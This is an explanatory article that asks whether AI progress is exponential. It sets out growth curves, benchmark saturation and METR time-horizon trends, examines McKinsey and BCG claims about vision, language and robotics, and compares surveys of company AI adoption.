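# Is AI progress exponential? The measured trends and the evidence from McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group

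## What would it mean for AI progress to be exponential?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly over the past decade, and many people describe the improvement as exponential rather than linear. Some of them cite reports by the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group as evidence. In everyday speech "exponential" just means "very fast", but in mathematics it means a specific pattern of growth, which measurements may or may not fit.

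Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, is one of the better-known people who say AI progress is exponential. In October 2026, he wrote in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that "we are living in an exponential" (Mollick, 2026). The International Institute for Analytics makes the opposite claim in the title of an older article, *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, which is undated but draws on a 2018 survey.

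### Four patterns of growth

Savings grow linearly if someone puts £100 in a drawer every month, because the gain is the same each month. Money in an account with compound interest grows exponentially, because the interest multiplies the balance by the same factor each period. A quantity that grows exponentially therefore takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000, and its speed of growth is usually given as this constant doubling time. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles every six months, and one that grows by half every year doubles about every 20 months.

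In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. A logistic, or S-shaped, curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, as a rabbit population does when it fills an island.

In these formulas, A₀ is the starting value, t is the time in years and D is the doubling time. Linear growth of c per year follows A₀ + ct. Exponential growth follows A₀ × 2^(t/D). A logistic curve with ceiling K follows K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D)), where D is the doubling time the quantity would have without a ceiling. Superexponential growth has no single formula, so the table below uses a case in which the yearly growth factor doubles each year (2, then 4, then 8). Every row starts at 1.

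| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential | 2^(t(t+1)/2) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 69 billion | 36 quadrillion |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

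In year 3 the exponential is at 8 and the logistic curve is at 7.5, a gap that noise in real data could easily hide. By year 10 the exponential is eleven times as high as the logistic curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows how closely these curves are related in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from an equation that economists use, in which a quantity A grows at the rate k × A^r. If r is 0, A grows linearly, because its size doesn't affect its growth. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, because its growth is proportional to its size. If r is above 1, A grows superexponentially and would reach infinity at a finite date. Not all superexponential growth does this, since a quantity with monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on would never reach infinity. Subtracting a braking term, kA²/K, from the exponential case gives the logistic curve. This term is negligible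 while A is small and cancels growth entirely when A reaches K.

Values of r between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Loose uses of "exponential" often include such growth. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), for instance, explains "exponential" as a number that "keeps going up faster". The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 fits that description, since each gain is bigger than the one before. But the factor from one term to the next falls from 4 to 2.25 to 1.8, so the doubling time gets longer. This growth is quadratic, the case where r is one half, rather than exponential.

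On an ordinary chart, curves that bend upwards look much alike, but a logarithmic scale shows how they differ. Equal distances on it represent equal factors, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of the exponential formula is log₂ A₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. The first five values in the exponential row of the table become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The superexponential row becomes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and still bends upwards, while the linear row becomes 0, 1, 1.6, 2, 2.3 and flattens. The logistic row is almost straight for four years and then flattens.

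Whether progress is exponential depends on which quantity is measured and in what unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the length of task that AI systems can complete, because this puts progress on a roughly linear scale. A straight line on that scale means that task length is growing exponentially. Some units are already logarithmic. Elo points, the standard rating of chess strength, measure the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so, as Ord points out, their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

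### Growth of what?

People who call AI progress exponential may mean growth in inputs, capabilities or effects. Inputs are the computing power, money and research that go into building AI systems. Capabilities are what the systems can do. Effects are the results in the world, such as how many people use AI and how much more they produce. These can grow at quite different rates, and the boom in AI investment depends on all three. Axios describes the industry as betting that the technology, demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data will all grow ever faster.

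The case for exponential growth is clearest for inputs, which come in natural units like dollars and arithmetic operations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, collects estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together, these make 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold a year, a doubling time of under four months. They add that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

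Exponential growth in inputs such as computing power can produce different rates of growth in capabilities. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, then exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in ability. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between, and allow for superexponential growth if AI systems come to speed up AI research itself.

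Capabilities are also much harder to quantify. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a trend with a seven-month doubling time and concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". Doubling every seven months does mean growing about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)), but that growth is in the metric the researchers fitted. Concluding that the systems are 3.3 times more capable requires a separate argument. As the essay *General capability* puts it, a pupil who gets six sums out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

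The older case for "linear" rests largely on AI's effects. The International Institute for Analytics gave reasons that were mostly about companies: AI took over single tasks rather than whole jobs, most organisations lacked the data to train it, and people with the right skills were scarce. These are good reasons to expect slow change in business, but they don't show how fast the technology itself was improving. The article also argued more directly that after sixty years of research an exponential technology "would have already conquered the world". This doesn't follow, because something that doubles every ten years grows only 64-fold in sixty years, and if it began very small it may still be small. AI systems have since moved well beyond what the article's "slow but meaningful progress" would suggest. Genewein and colleagues list feats that include moving a 500,000-line program from one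 programming language to another in under two weeks.

Even if AI progress is exponential, its effects may lag. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) says that AI is on an exponential curve and that human systems are slow to keep up with it. Some optimists go further and argue that productivity gains aren't visible yet because the early part of an exponential looks flat. PA Consulting reports this argument but doubts it because true exponentials are rare in nature. A stronger objection is that an exponential looks flat at the start only on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, it climbs at the same slope from the first year, so if productivity gains from AI were small and doubling, good enough data would show the doubling now.

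### Benchmarks and saturation

Most evidence about capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark might consist of several hundred exam questions, with the percentage of right answers as the score. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can compare a result from 2024 with one from 2026. But fixed questions also lead to what researchers call saturation, when the best systems answer nearly everything correctly and their scores are too close to the maximum to separate better systems from worse ones.

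Benchmark saturation is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. For each benchmark, it took the five best scores and divided the gap between first and fifth place by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the ratio is small, the ranking could easily be luck. The paper converted this ratio into an index from 0 to 1, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, which it classes as high or very high saturation. The index measures only how tightly the leaders cluster, so five models stuck together at 40% would also score high, a case for which Akhtar and colleagues prefer the word "stagnation". The 29 benchmarks therefore no longer distinguish the leading models, but some may still have plenty of unsolved questions.

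Benchmarks with large test sets held up better than those with small ones. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but the sample included only four secret benchmarks, so this evidence is weak. Even on a well-kept benchmark, scores can top out below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which some automatic checks rejected working solutions.

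### Shrinking gains and halving errors

Whether AI progress looks exponential can depend on which number one plots. Suppose that the best AI system each year takes the same long exam.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Error rate | Questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 40 |

The system's error rate halves each year, which is exponential decline. The number of questions it gets through per mistake therefore doubles each year, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of one year. But the gains in accuracy also halve each year, so on a chart of the scores, progress appears to be slowing.

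The second description can matter a lot in practice. Suppose a job has many steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability p^n. It therefore succeeds half the time on jobs of log 0.5 / log p steps, which is about 3, 7, 14 and 27 steps for the four years in the table. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to show that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can accompany exponential growth in the length of task a system completes. The assumptions are strong, because real systems sometimes catch and repair their own mistakes, and sometimes one mistake makes the next more likely.

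The error rate is not always the better measure. *General capability* contrasts an autopilot, where nearly all the value lies in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, with scientific discovery, where a system that succeeds only occasionally could already be transformative. Raising the success rate from 95% to 97.5% may matter more for an autopilot than raising it from 80% to 90%, but it hardly matters for scientific discovery.

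### Why a percentage cannot keep doubling

A percentage score may grow exponentially for a while at the low end, but it cannot do so for long because it cannot exceed 100%. A score of 10% can double only three times, to 20%, 40% and 80%, and a score of 1% can double only six times.

Mollick ran into this problem with an earlier set of charts, which fitted exponential curves to percentage scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* extended the curve for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI systems' work with that of human experts. The curve stood at 87% in early March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around April 21 and reach 110% by summer, which is impossible for a percentage score. Mollick had conceded in a post on X that the improvement was "technically" logistic, but the essay with the charts didn't mention this.

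The critic is right about the curves, but the charts don't show that AI improvement itself is logistic and slowing, as the critic concludes. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten as they approach it, whether the systems' underlying ability is levelling off, growing steadily or accelerating. Showing a real slowdown would require a measure on which the best systems still have room to improve.

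Mollick's October charts are stronger evidence, because the two main ones show quantities without a built-in maximum. One is the price of a correct answer on a set of questions that regularly stump graduate students, which fell from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent, a factor of 750. The other is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% chance of success. It rose from four minutes to 17 hours, which Mollick correctly counts as eight doublings. Any rising curve could join those two endpoints, so the case for exponential growth depends on the models released in between, whose gains Mollick calls "startlingly regular". The series stops at 17 hours, and METR, the organisation that runs the test, said that its current methods could no longer measure the best systems accurately.

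## What do McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group say about gains in vision, language and motion control?

Neither McKinsey nor Boston Consulting Group (BCG) appears to have published a report that measures yearly gains in vision, language and motion control. McKinsey has published a doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete, and in about 2017 its researchers gave an earlier and a later score for image recognition. The firm has also estimated when machines will match people at various abilities. BCG has sorted robots' abilities into five levels but has not given a growth rate for any of them.

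Many of these figures are estimates or come from someone else's measurements, but McKinsey has done a little testing itself. *What's the future of generative AI?* describes a trial in which 40 McKinsey developers used generative AI tools. They spent 45–50% less time documenting code and 35–45% less time writing it, but saved less than 10% of their time on highly complex tasks. The trial measured how much one generation of tools sped up one group of people. To show a trend, McKinsey would have had to repeat it with later tools.

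### McKinsey's doubling times

McKinsey's strongest statement about AI capabilities comes from a September 2026 paper on how AI interacts with power grids, companies, governments and the public. The paper describes model capabilities as "improving exponentially, doubling every few months by some recent measures". Its main evidence is a single trend, the growing complexity of the tasks that AI can "reliably handle", measured by the time a human expert would need for them. McKinsey estimates that this has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold each year.

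These figures match those of METR, whose time-horizon test Mollick's charts use. McKinsey describes no experiments of its own here, so METR is very probably the source. But McKinsey's wording differs from METR's in ways that make the trend sound stronger.

The biggest change is the word "reliably". Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* covers METR's original study, in which the seven-month doubling time applied to tasks that AI systems completed half the time. Few people would call that reliable. The systems succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and about 10% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. The tasks they handled reliably, in the everyday sense, were therefore much shorter than the headline length. The length of those tasks may have doubled just as quickly, but that would need its own measurement.

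McKinsey also writes of "complexity", as Live Science does in its headline, but METR measures time. Long tasks are often complex, but copying out a telephone directory takes days and is very simple. When task length doubles, complexity doubles only if the two rise in proportion.

These numbers also don't fit a single exponential trend, which would have a constant doubling time, because theirs falls from seven months to four. If the change is real, growth has either been faster than exponential or shifted from one exponential trend to a steeper one. McKinsey attributes the pace partly to AI's growing role in AI research, since existing models can write code, generate data and run evaluations for the next generation, but it doesn't estimate how much this contributes.

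The trend also gives little information about the three abilities separately. METR's tasks are computer work, so success on them depends heavily on language and reasoning and doesn't involve moving a robot. McKinsey counts robots among AI's capabilities but gives no doubling time for robots or vision.

Its other striking example is hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could, without human help, carry out multi-step attacks on test networks that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models in the institute's tests could barely complete beginner-level tasks. This is good evidence of fast progress, because it comes from direct tests by an organisation that doesn't sell the models. But McKinsey gives only a start and an end point, which fit linear progress as well as exponential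 progress.

McKinsey contrasts the growth in capabilities with progress in building data centres, power grids, chip factories and mines, which it calls "more linear". Its argument rests mostly on delays:

- In 2023, buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for servers with Nvidia's H100 chip, because only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package the chips with memory on the scale that AI companies wanted.
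- The median new US power plant now takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, up from less than two years in 2008.
- Microsoft had AI chips that it couldn't use, because it lacked data centre space with power.

These examples show that infrastructure is slow to build, but not that it grows linearly. McKinsey seems to use "linear" to mean "slow" here. Suppose that every power plant takes five years to connect, and that developers start 30% more plants each year than the year before. Five years later, the number of plants that open each year will also rise by 30% a year, which is exponential growth. Spending on hardware is also growing exponentially, by about 2.5-fold a year, according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues collected. McKinsey may well be right that mines and power lines grow linearly, but waiting times can't show whether they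 do.

### What BCG means by "nonlinear"

BCG's main statement about robots is that progress in physical AI is "inherently nonlinear" (Buchner, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2026, *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today*). Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles. Even in its mathematical sense, "nonlinear" wouldn't mean that progress is exponential, because the term covers every pattern except a straight line, including growth that speeds up, slows down, or stops and starts.

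Judging by their explanation, the consultants mean that different abilities mature at different speeds. Perception has advanced rapidly, thanks to modern computer vision and simulation, but handling objects and reasoning about physical cause and effect have proved much harder. This could all be true even if each ability were improving linearly.

Buchner and colleagues connect this unevenness to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often very hard for machines, and vice versa. Almost anyone can pick up an oddly shaped object or walk through a cluttered room, but robots struggle with both. The consultants warn that people can mistake a humanoid robot's impressive movements for general progress when its dexterity and reasoning are still poor.

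To separate what works from what makes a good demonstration, they divide physical AI into five levels.

| Level | What the robot can do | State of the technology, according to BCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit programming | Repeat preset movements precisely in a controlled setting | Mature and common |
| 2. Visual perception | Recognise objects and work out their position and orientation | Already useful in industry |
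| 3. Dexterous manipulation | Handle soft or varied objects by coordinating sight, movement and force | Works in well-defined settings, often only on the robot that learned the skill |
| 4. Workflow planning | Turn a general goal into a sequence of steps | Works in some semi-structured settings, but can't reliably judge whether a plan will succeed in unfamiliar conditions |
| 5. Reasoning | Predict the consequences of its actions and choose between them | Largely aspirational |

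Putting a plate in a dishwasher is a Level 2 or 3 task. Cleaning the whole kitchen requires Level 5, because the robot has to work out which jobs depend on which, cope with uncertainty and change its plans when something is in the way.

Buchner and colleagues think the gap between Levels 4 and 5 is the one people most often overlook. A Level 4 robot uses a language model to break a goal into steps that are plausible given the patterns the model has learned, but the plan can still fail because a shelf is too weak or a drawer is stuck. A Level 5 robot would have an internal model of the world that lets it foresee such problems.

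Researchers disagree about how to build a world model. Some train systems to generate detailed pictures of what will happen next, which takes a lot of computing power and can produce scenes that look right but break the laws of physics. Others train systems to predict only a compact description of the world's state. These systems are more efficient but harder to check, because they produce no pictures. Buchner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

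The five levels are a sensible guide for a company considering buying robots, but they can't show how fast robots are improving. The levels don't mark equal amounts of progress, so the step from Level 4 to Level 5 may be many times larger than the step from Level 1 to Level 2. Buchner and colleagues give no dates for the levels, and robots needn't reach them in order. For example, planning at Level 4 draws on language models, so it can improve quickly while the robot's hands remain clumsy.

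The article also complicates the idea of yearly gains in motion control. Factory robots have long been very good at moving an arm accurately along a set path. Buchner and colleagues write that for decades the main constraint on industrial automation was perception, because robots could move precisely but needed each part in exactly the right place. Motion control, as the term is used here, also includes walking, grasping and handling objects. The recent progress that BCG describes is mostly in handling, where a robot has to adjust its grip and force as it goes.

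### The figures for robots

Buchner and colleagues' article for BCG gives few numbers on what robots can do, and on perception it mainly estimates costs. About 75% of the total cost of a traditional robotics project goes to setting up the robot and re-engineering the system when products change. Buchner and colleagues calculate that newer software can cut this part by up to half, or 37.5% of the total. This figure comes from BCG's own analysis and measures money saved rather than how well robots see. The article's examples are Foxconn robots that pick electronic parts out of unsorted bins, and a project by Google's robotics group Intrinsic and the machine maker TRUMPF to handle shiny sheet-metal parts. It doesn't give a success rate for either.

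The main figure for dexterity comes from Amazon, whose Vulcan robot stores and picks goods in warehouses. According to Buchner and colleagues, Amazon reports that Vulcan can reliably handle around 75% of the more than one million items in its catalogue. It can grasp unfamiliar objects, pull items out of tightly packed bins and choose where to grip them.

The 75% figure is impressive, but it is the share of item types that Vulcan can handle reliably, not its success rate or the share of customers' orders it could handle. The share of orders depends on how often customers buy the remaining 25% of item types. The 75% figure also depends heavily on what Amazon counts as "reliably".

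This is a single figure with no earlier one to compare it with, so Vulcan's share might have been 20% or 70% the year before. Even in a full series, the percentage could not rise above 100%, so the number of items Vulcan handles between failures might be a better measure of growth, provided that Amazon kept the mix of items the same.

Buchner and colleagues also say that Vulcan's success may not carry over to other robots, because a skill learned on one robot doesn't readily transfer to another with different joints, sensors or grippers. Engineers have to collect new data on the new machine in realistic conditions, and performance can fall quickly outside the training setting. The consultants expect the next breakthrough to depend more on solving this problem than on gathering more data.

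McKinsey gives yearly growth rates for robotics, but they are for funding and patents, not for vision, language or motion control. *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* reports that annual funding for general-purpose robots grew fivefold from 2022 to 2024, from around $200 million to more than $1 billion. That is about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. Patent filings have grown by 40% a year since 2022, doubling about every two years. Both trends could be exponential, but a few years are too few to tell, and funding started from a low base.

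Neither shows that robots are improving at the same rate. Investors may put five times as much money into robotics because robots have become much better, because they expect big improvements, or because other investors are doing it. If handling objects is as hard as BCG suggests, a lot of that money could go into modest improvements.

### From 70% to 96%

The clearest figure for vision is much older. Vox's *The new spring of artificial intelligence*, an article on McKinsey research that the firm republished on its German careers site, reported that machines recognised images correctly 96% of the time, up from 70% five years earlier. People scored 95%. The republished article has no date, but it cites research from 2017 and says General Motors bought the self-driving company Cruise the year before it was written. That purchase took place in 2016, so the scores run from about 2012 to 2017.

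The writers don't name the test. The figure of 95% for people is close to the usual estimate for ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the time, so the scores may come from there. The two machine scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, and readers can't check that without the name.

Even if both scores are right, they fit more than one kind of growth. Accuracy rose 26 percentage points in five years, or 5.2 points a year if the growth was linear. It could instead have grown exponentially, by about 6.5% a year. Or the error rate could have declined exponentially. It fell from 30% to 4%, a factor of 7.5, so it would have halved 2.9 times, or about once every 21 months. The table shows the accuracy each reading gives for the years in between and the year after.

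| Reading | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises by 5.2 points a year | 70% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 96% | 101.2% |
| Accuracy grows by 6.5% a year | 70% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 84.6% | 90.1% | 96% | 102.3% |
| Error rate falls by a third a year | 70% | 80.0% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 96% | 97.3% |

The last two rows are both exponential, but they give very different impressions of the pace of progress. Someone could truthfully report that accuracy was on course to double every 11 years or that the error rate was halving every 21 months.

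A score from 2014 would have made it much easier to tell the bottom row from the others, because it is six or seven points higher that year. The top two rows never differ by more than about a point between 2012 and 2017, so telling them apart would have required very precise scores. Both would pass 100% in 2018, so neither trend could have continued. The error rate could have kept falling, but this doesn't show that a steady fall correctly describes the previous five years. Perhaps most of the gain came from one breakthrough in 2013, with small improvements afterwards.

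In the same passage, the writers report that Amazon's robots could cut the time between a customer's click and shipping from an hour to 15 minutes, using half the space that people needed. This compares robots with human workers, so it doesn't show how much the robots had improved. It also describes the performance of a whole warehouse, which depends on layout and software as well as on the robots' movements. The passage gives no figure for language.

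### Forecasts of human-level performance

McKinsey has also estimated when machines will reach human-level performance, and it has greatly changed some of those estimates. A chart in *What's the future of generative AI?* compares the firm's 2017 estimates with those from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It gives a range of years for each of eleven abilities that people use at work. The years below are approximate medians.

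| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 |
| Generating language | – | No change |
| Sensory perception | – | No change |

The estimate for understanding language moved the most, by 30 years. The estimate for sensory perception, the closest match to vision, didn't move. The chart has no estimate for motion control because none of its eleven abilities is a motor skill. McKinsey also writes that in some cases machines will reach human performance 40 years sooner than experts had thought. No median estimate moved that far, so the 40-year figure presumably refers to a higher standard, such as matching the top quarter of people.

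In 2017, McKinsey expected machines to take 38 years to understand language as well as people. In 2023, it expected them to take two, so 36 years' worth of expected improvement seems to have happened in six. This change in the forecast doesn't establish that progress was exponential. The forecast would have changed just as much if progress had been linear and much faster than McKinsey assumed, or if machines had been closer to human level in 2017 than anyone realised. The chart's listed sources are McKinsey's own occupation database and analysis, so the dates are the firm's judgements rather than extrapolations from test scores.

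Buchner and colleagues say that perception has advanced rapidly, but McKinsey did not change its estimate for it. The two are compatible, because fast progress doesn't change a forecast if the forecasters already expected it. A revised date therefore shows how far progress differed from expectations, rather than how fast it was.

McKinsey's estimates of how much work AI could automate are broadly consistent with BCG's view that progress is uneven. According to McKinsey, generative AI raised the share of work that technology could automate by 39 percentage points for educators and workforce trainers, and by 30 points for business and legal professionals, but by only 4 points for builders and agricultural workers. The share rose much more for jobs that consist mainly of reading, writing and talking than for manual jobs.

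McKinsey's later report, *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), estimates that technology could theoretically automate more than half of current US work hours. Fortune (2026) gives the total as 57%, with 44% for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer, and 13% for robots. The robot share depends partly on how many of those hours involve physical work, so its smaller size doesn't necessarily mean that robots are worse at their work than agents are at theirs.

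These percentages describe what was technically possible at one time, and even a series of them would be a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. The share of hours that could be automated could jump after a small advance in a very common task, such as answering routine emails, but would barely change after a large advance in something few people do for a living, such as proving theorems. In *Agents, robots, and us*, McKinsey also cautions that the figure isn't a forecast of job losses and that adoption will take time.

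### Commercial interests

Both firms sell advice on AI to companies, so they have a reason to make it look important. The Next Web's article *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* calls McKinsey both the most credible mainstream voice on AI's puzzling effects on productivity and the firm whose consulting work depends most directly on selling companies a solution. McKinsey's partners often talk about very large sums. In the firm's *The age of thinking machines*, for example, partner Ani Kelkar expects robotics and physical AI to create at least a trillion dollars in economic value by 2040.

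But both firms also publish warnings that a sales pitch would leave out. Buchner and colleagues write that humanoid robots could become one of the largest misallocations of industrial capital in recent years. They note that forecasts of annual sales in 2030 range from under one million robots to more than six million, and that the case for humanoids depends on reasoning abilities that don't yet exist. McKinsey compares the boom in AI infrastructure with the railway and internet booms, which left many investors with losses. It also tells investors not to mistake rapid growth in one part of the AI economy for rapid growth in another.

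These warnings make the firms more believable, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because warnings also help sell consulting. Buchner and colleagues follow their warning with advice on planning investments in robotics, a service BCG offers. McKinsey argues that the AI tools are ready and that companies haven't reorganised to use them, and helping companies reorganise is a large part of McKinsey's business. That diagnosis may be correct, but it deserves more scepticism than the doubling times, which match figures from an organisation that doesn't sell consulting.

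BCG's estimate of savings on robot set-up and McKinsey's estimate of the share of work hours that could be automated also need outside confirmation, because they rest on the firms' own analysis. Amazon reported the Vulcan figure and has an interest in it, because it built the robot.

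## What can surveys of companies show about the pace of AI progress?

McKinsey and BCG also survey managers every year about whether their organisations use AI, how much they plan to spend on it and whether it has raised profits. The answers describe what companies do with AI, which can change much faster or more slowly than the technology itself.

### What McKinsey and BCG asked

McKinsey ran its latest survey online in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Most (89%) said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, but only 37% said AI had added anything to its operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

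Regular use in one function is a low bar. A firm whose marketing team drafts adverts with a chatbot would answer yes, and so would a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI. A better AI model can't change the answer of a company that already says yes.

The profit figure is the share of respondents who reported a gain from AI, whatever its size. A company where AI raised profits by 0.1% counts the same as one where it raised them by 4%, so the gains could have grown while the share stayed at 37%. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, so large gains don't seem to have spread to many more companies.

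For *AI Radar 2026*, BCG (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. They expected their organisations to invest about 1.7% of revenue in AI in 2026, up from about 0.8% in 2025. This spending includes training, data and outside help as well as technology. Of the respondents, 94% said they would keep investing even if AI didn't pay off within a year. Half of the chief executives thought their own jobs depended on getting AI right, which gives them a strong reason to spend on it whatever the technology can do.

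BCG's *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026) describes a survey of 152 chief executives, nearly nine in ten of whom reported benefits "in targeted areas". This higher figure is compatible with McKinsey's 37%, because a company can save money in its call centre without any visible effect on its total profit. Some of McKinsey's respondents reported savings in particular functions but no effect on the organisation's profit.

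### Nine in ten or one in four?

The US Census Bureau finds far less use of AI than McKinsey does. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the bureau's figure as 25.0% of US businesses. The figure comes from a survey that covers 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups and gets about 20,000 responses every two weeks.

Much of the gap comes from company size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workers. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so its figure mostly describes small firms. McKinsey adjusts its results for the size of each country's economy but not for company size, and more than a third of its respondents work for very large companies.

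Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether a survey counts all firms equally or weights them by number of employees. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,000. If the big firm and 20 of the small ones use AI, 21% of firms use it, but 60% of employees work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

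Firm size can't explain the whole gap, however. In October 2026, only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, according to Census figures charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, still well short of 89%.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "in any of its business functions", the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%. As the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out, the rise came from companies that were already using AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question left out. The main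 European survey asks about eight AI technologies by name, and the St. Louis Fed's economists think such a list picks up uses that a single general question misses.

The surveys also differ in who answers them. Someone with an interest in AI is probably more likely to complete a McKinsey survey about it, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to say that their firms use it. In the Census survey, about one in ten respondents didn't know whether their business used AI, a share that has since risen to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Even if all of those businesses used AI, the Census figure would be only about 39%.

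Allen compares three surveys of the same country in the same season, and their results differ almost as much as McKinsey's and the Census Bureau's do.

| US survey, late 2025 | Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
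| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the variation comes from what each survey counts and which firms it samples. Someone who quoted the 18% one year and the 78% the next could report that AI use had more than quadrupled when only the survey had changed.

### Comparing one year with the next

Even within one survey, a change in results between years is informative only if the question and the mix of respondents stayed the same. McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times. The 2017 figure comes from IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*, and the others come from McKinsey's chart.

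| Years | What counted as using AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Using it in a core part of the business or at scale | 20% |
| 2018–19 | Building at least one AI capability into processes or products | 47%, then 58% |
| 2020–24 | Having adopted it in at least one function | 50% in 2020, 55% in 2023, 78% in 2024 |
| 2025–26 | Using it regularly in at least one function | 88%, then 89% |

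The share more than doubled in 2018, when the definition became easier to meet, and fell by eight points in 2020, when it changed again. One organisation in twelve probably didn't give up AI that year. The rise from 55% to 78% is much better evidence of a real change, because the definition stayed the same and ChatGPT had recently made AI easy to use.

The Census series has a similar break. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives its first reading, from September 2023, as 3.7%. Part of the nearly sevenfold rise to 25.0% over the next three years came from the broader question. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, to comply with an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence". The share of "do not know" answers was higher afterwards, but according to IBTimes UK, nobody has established a link.

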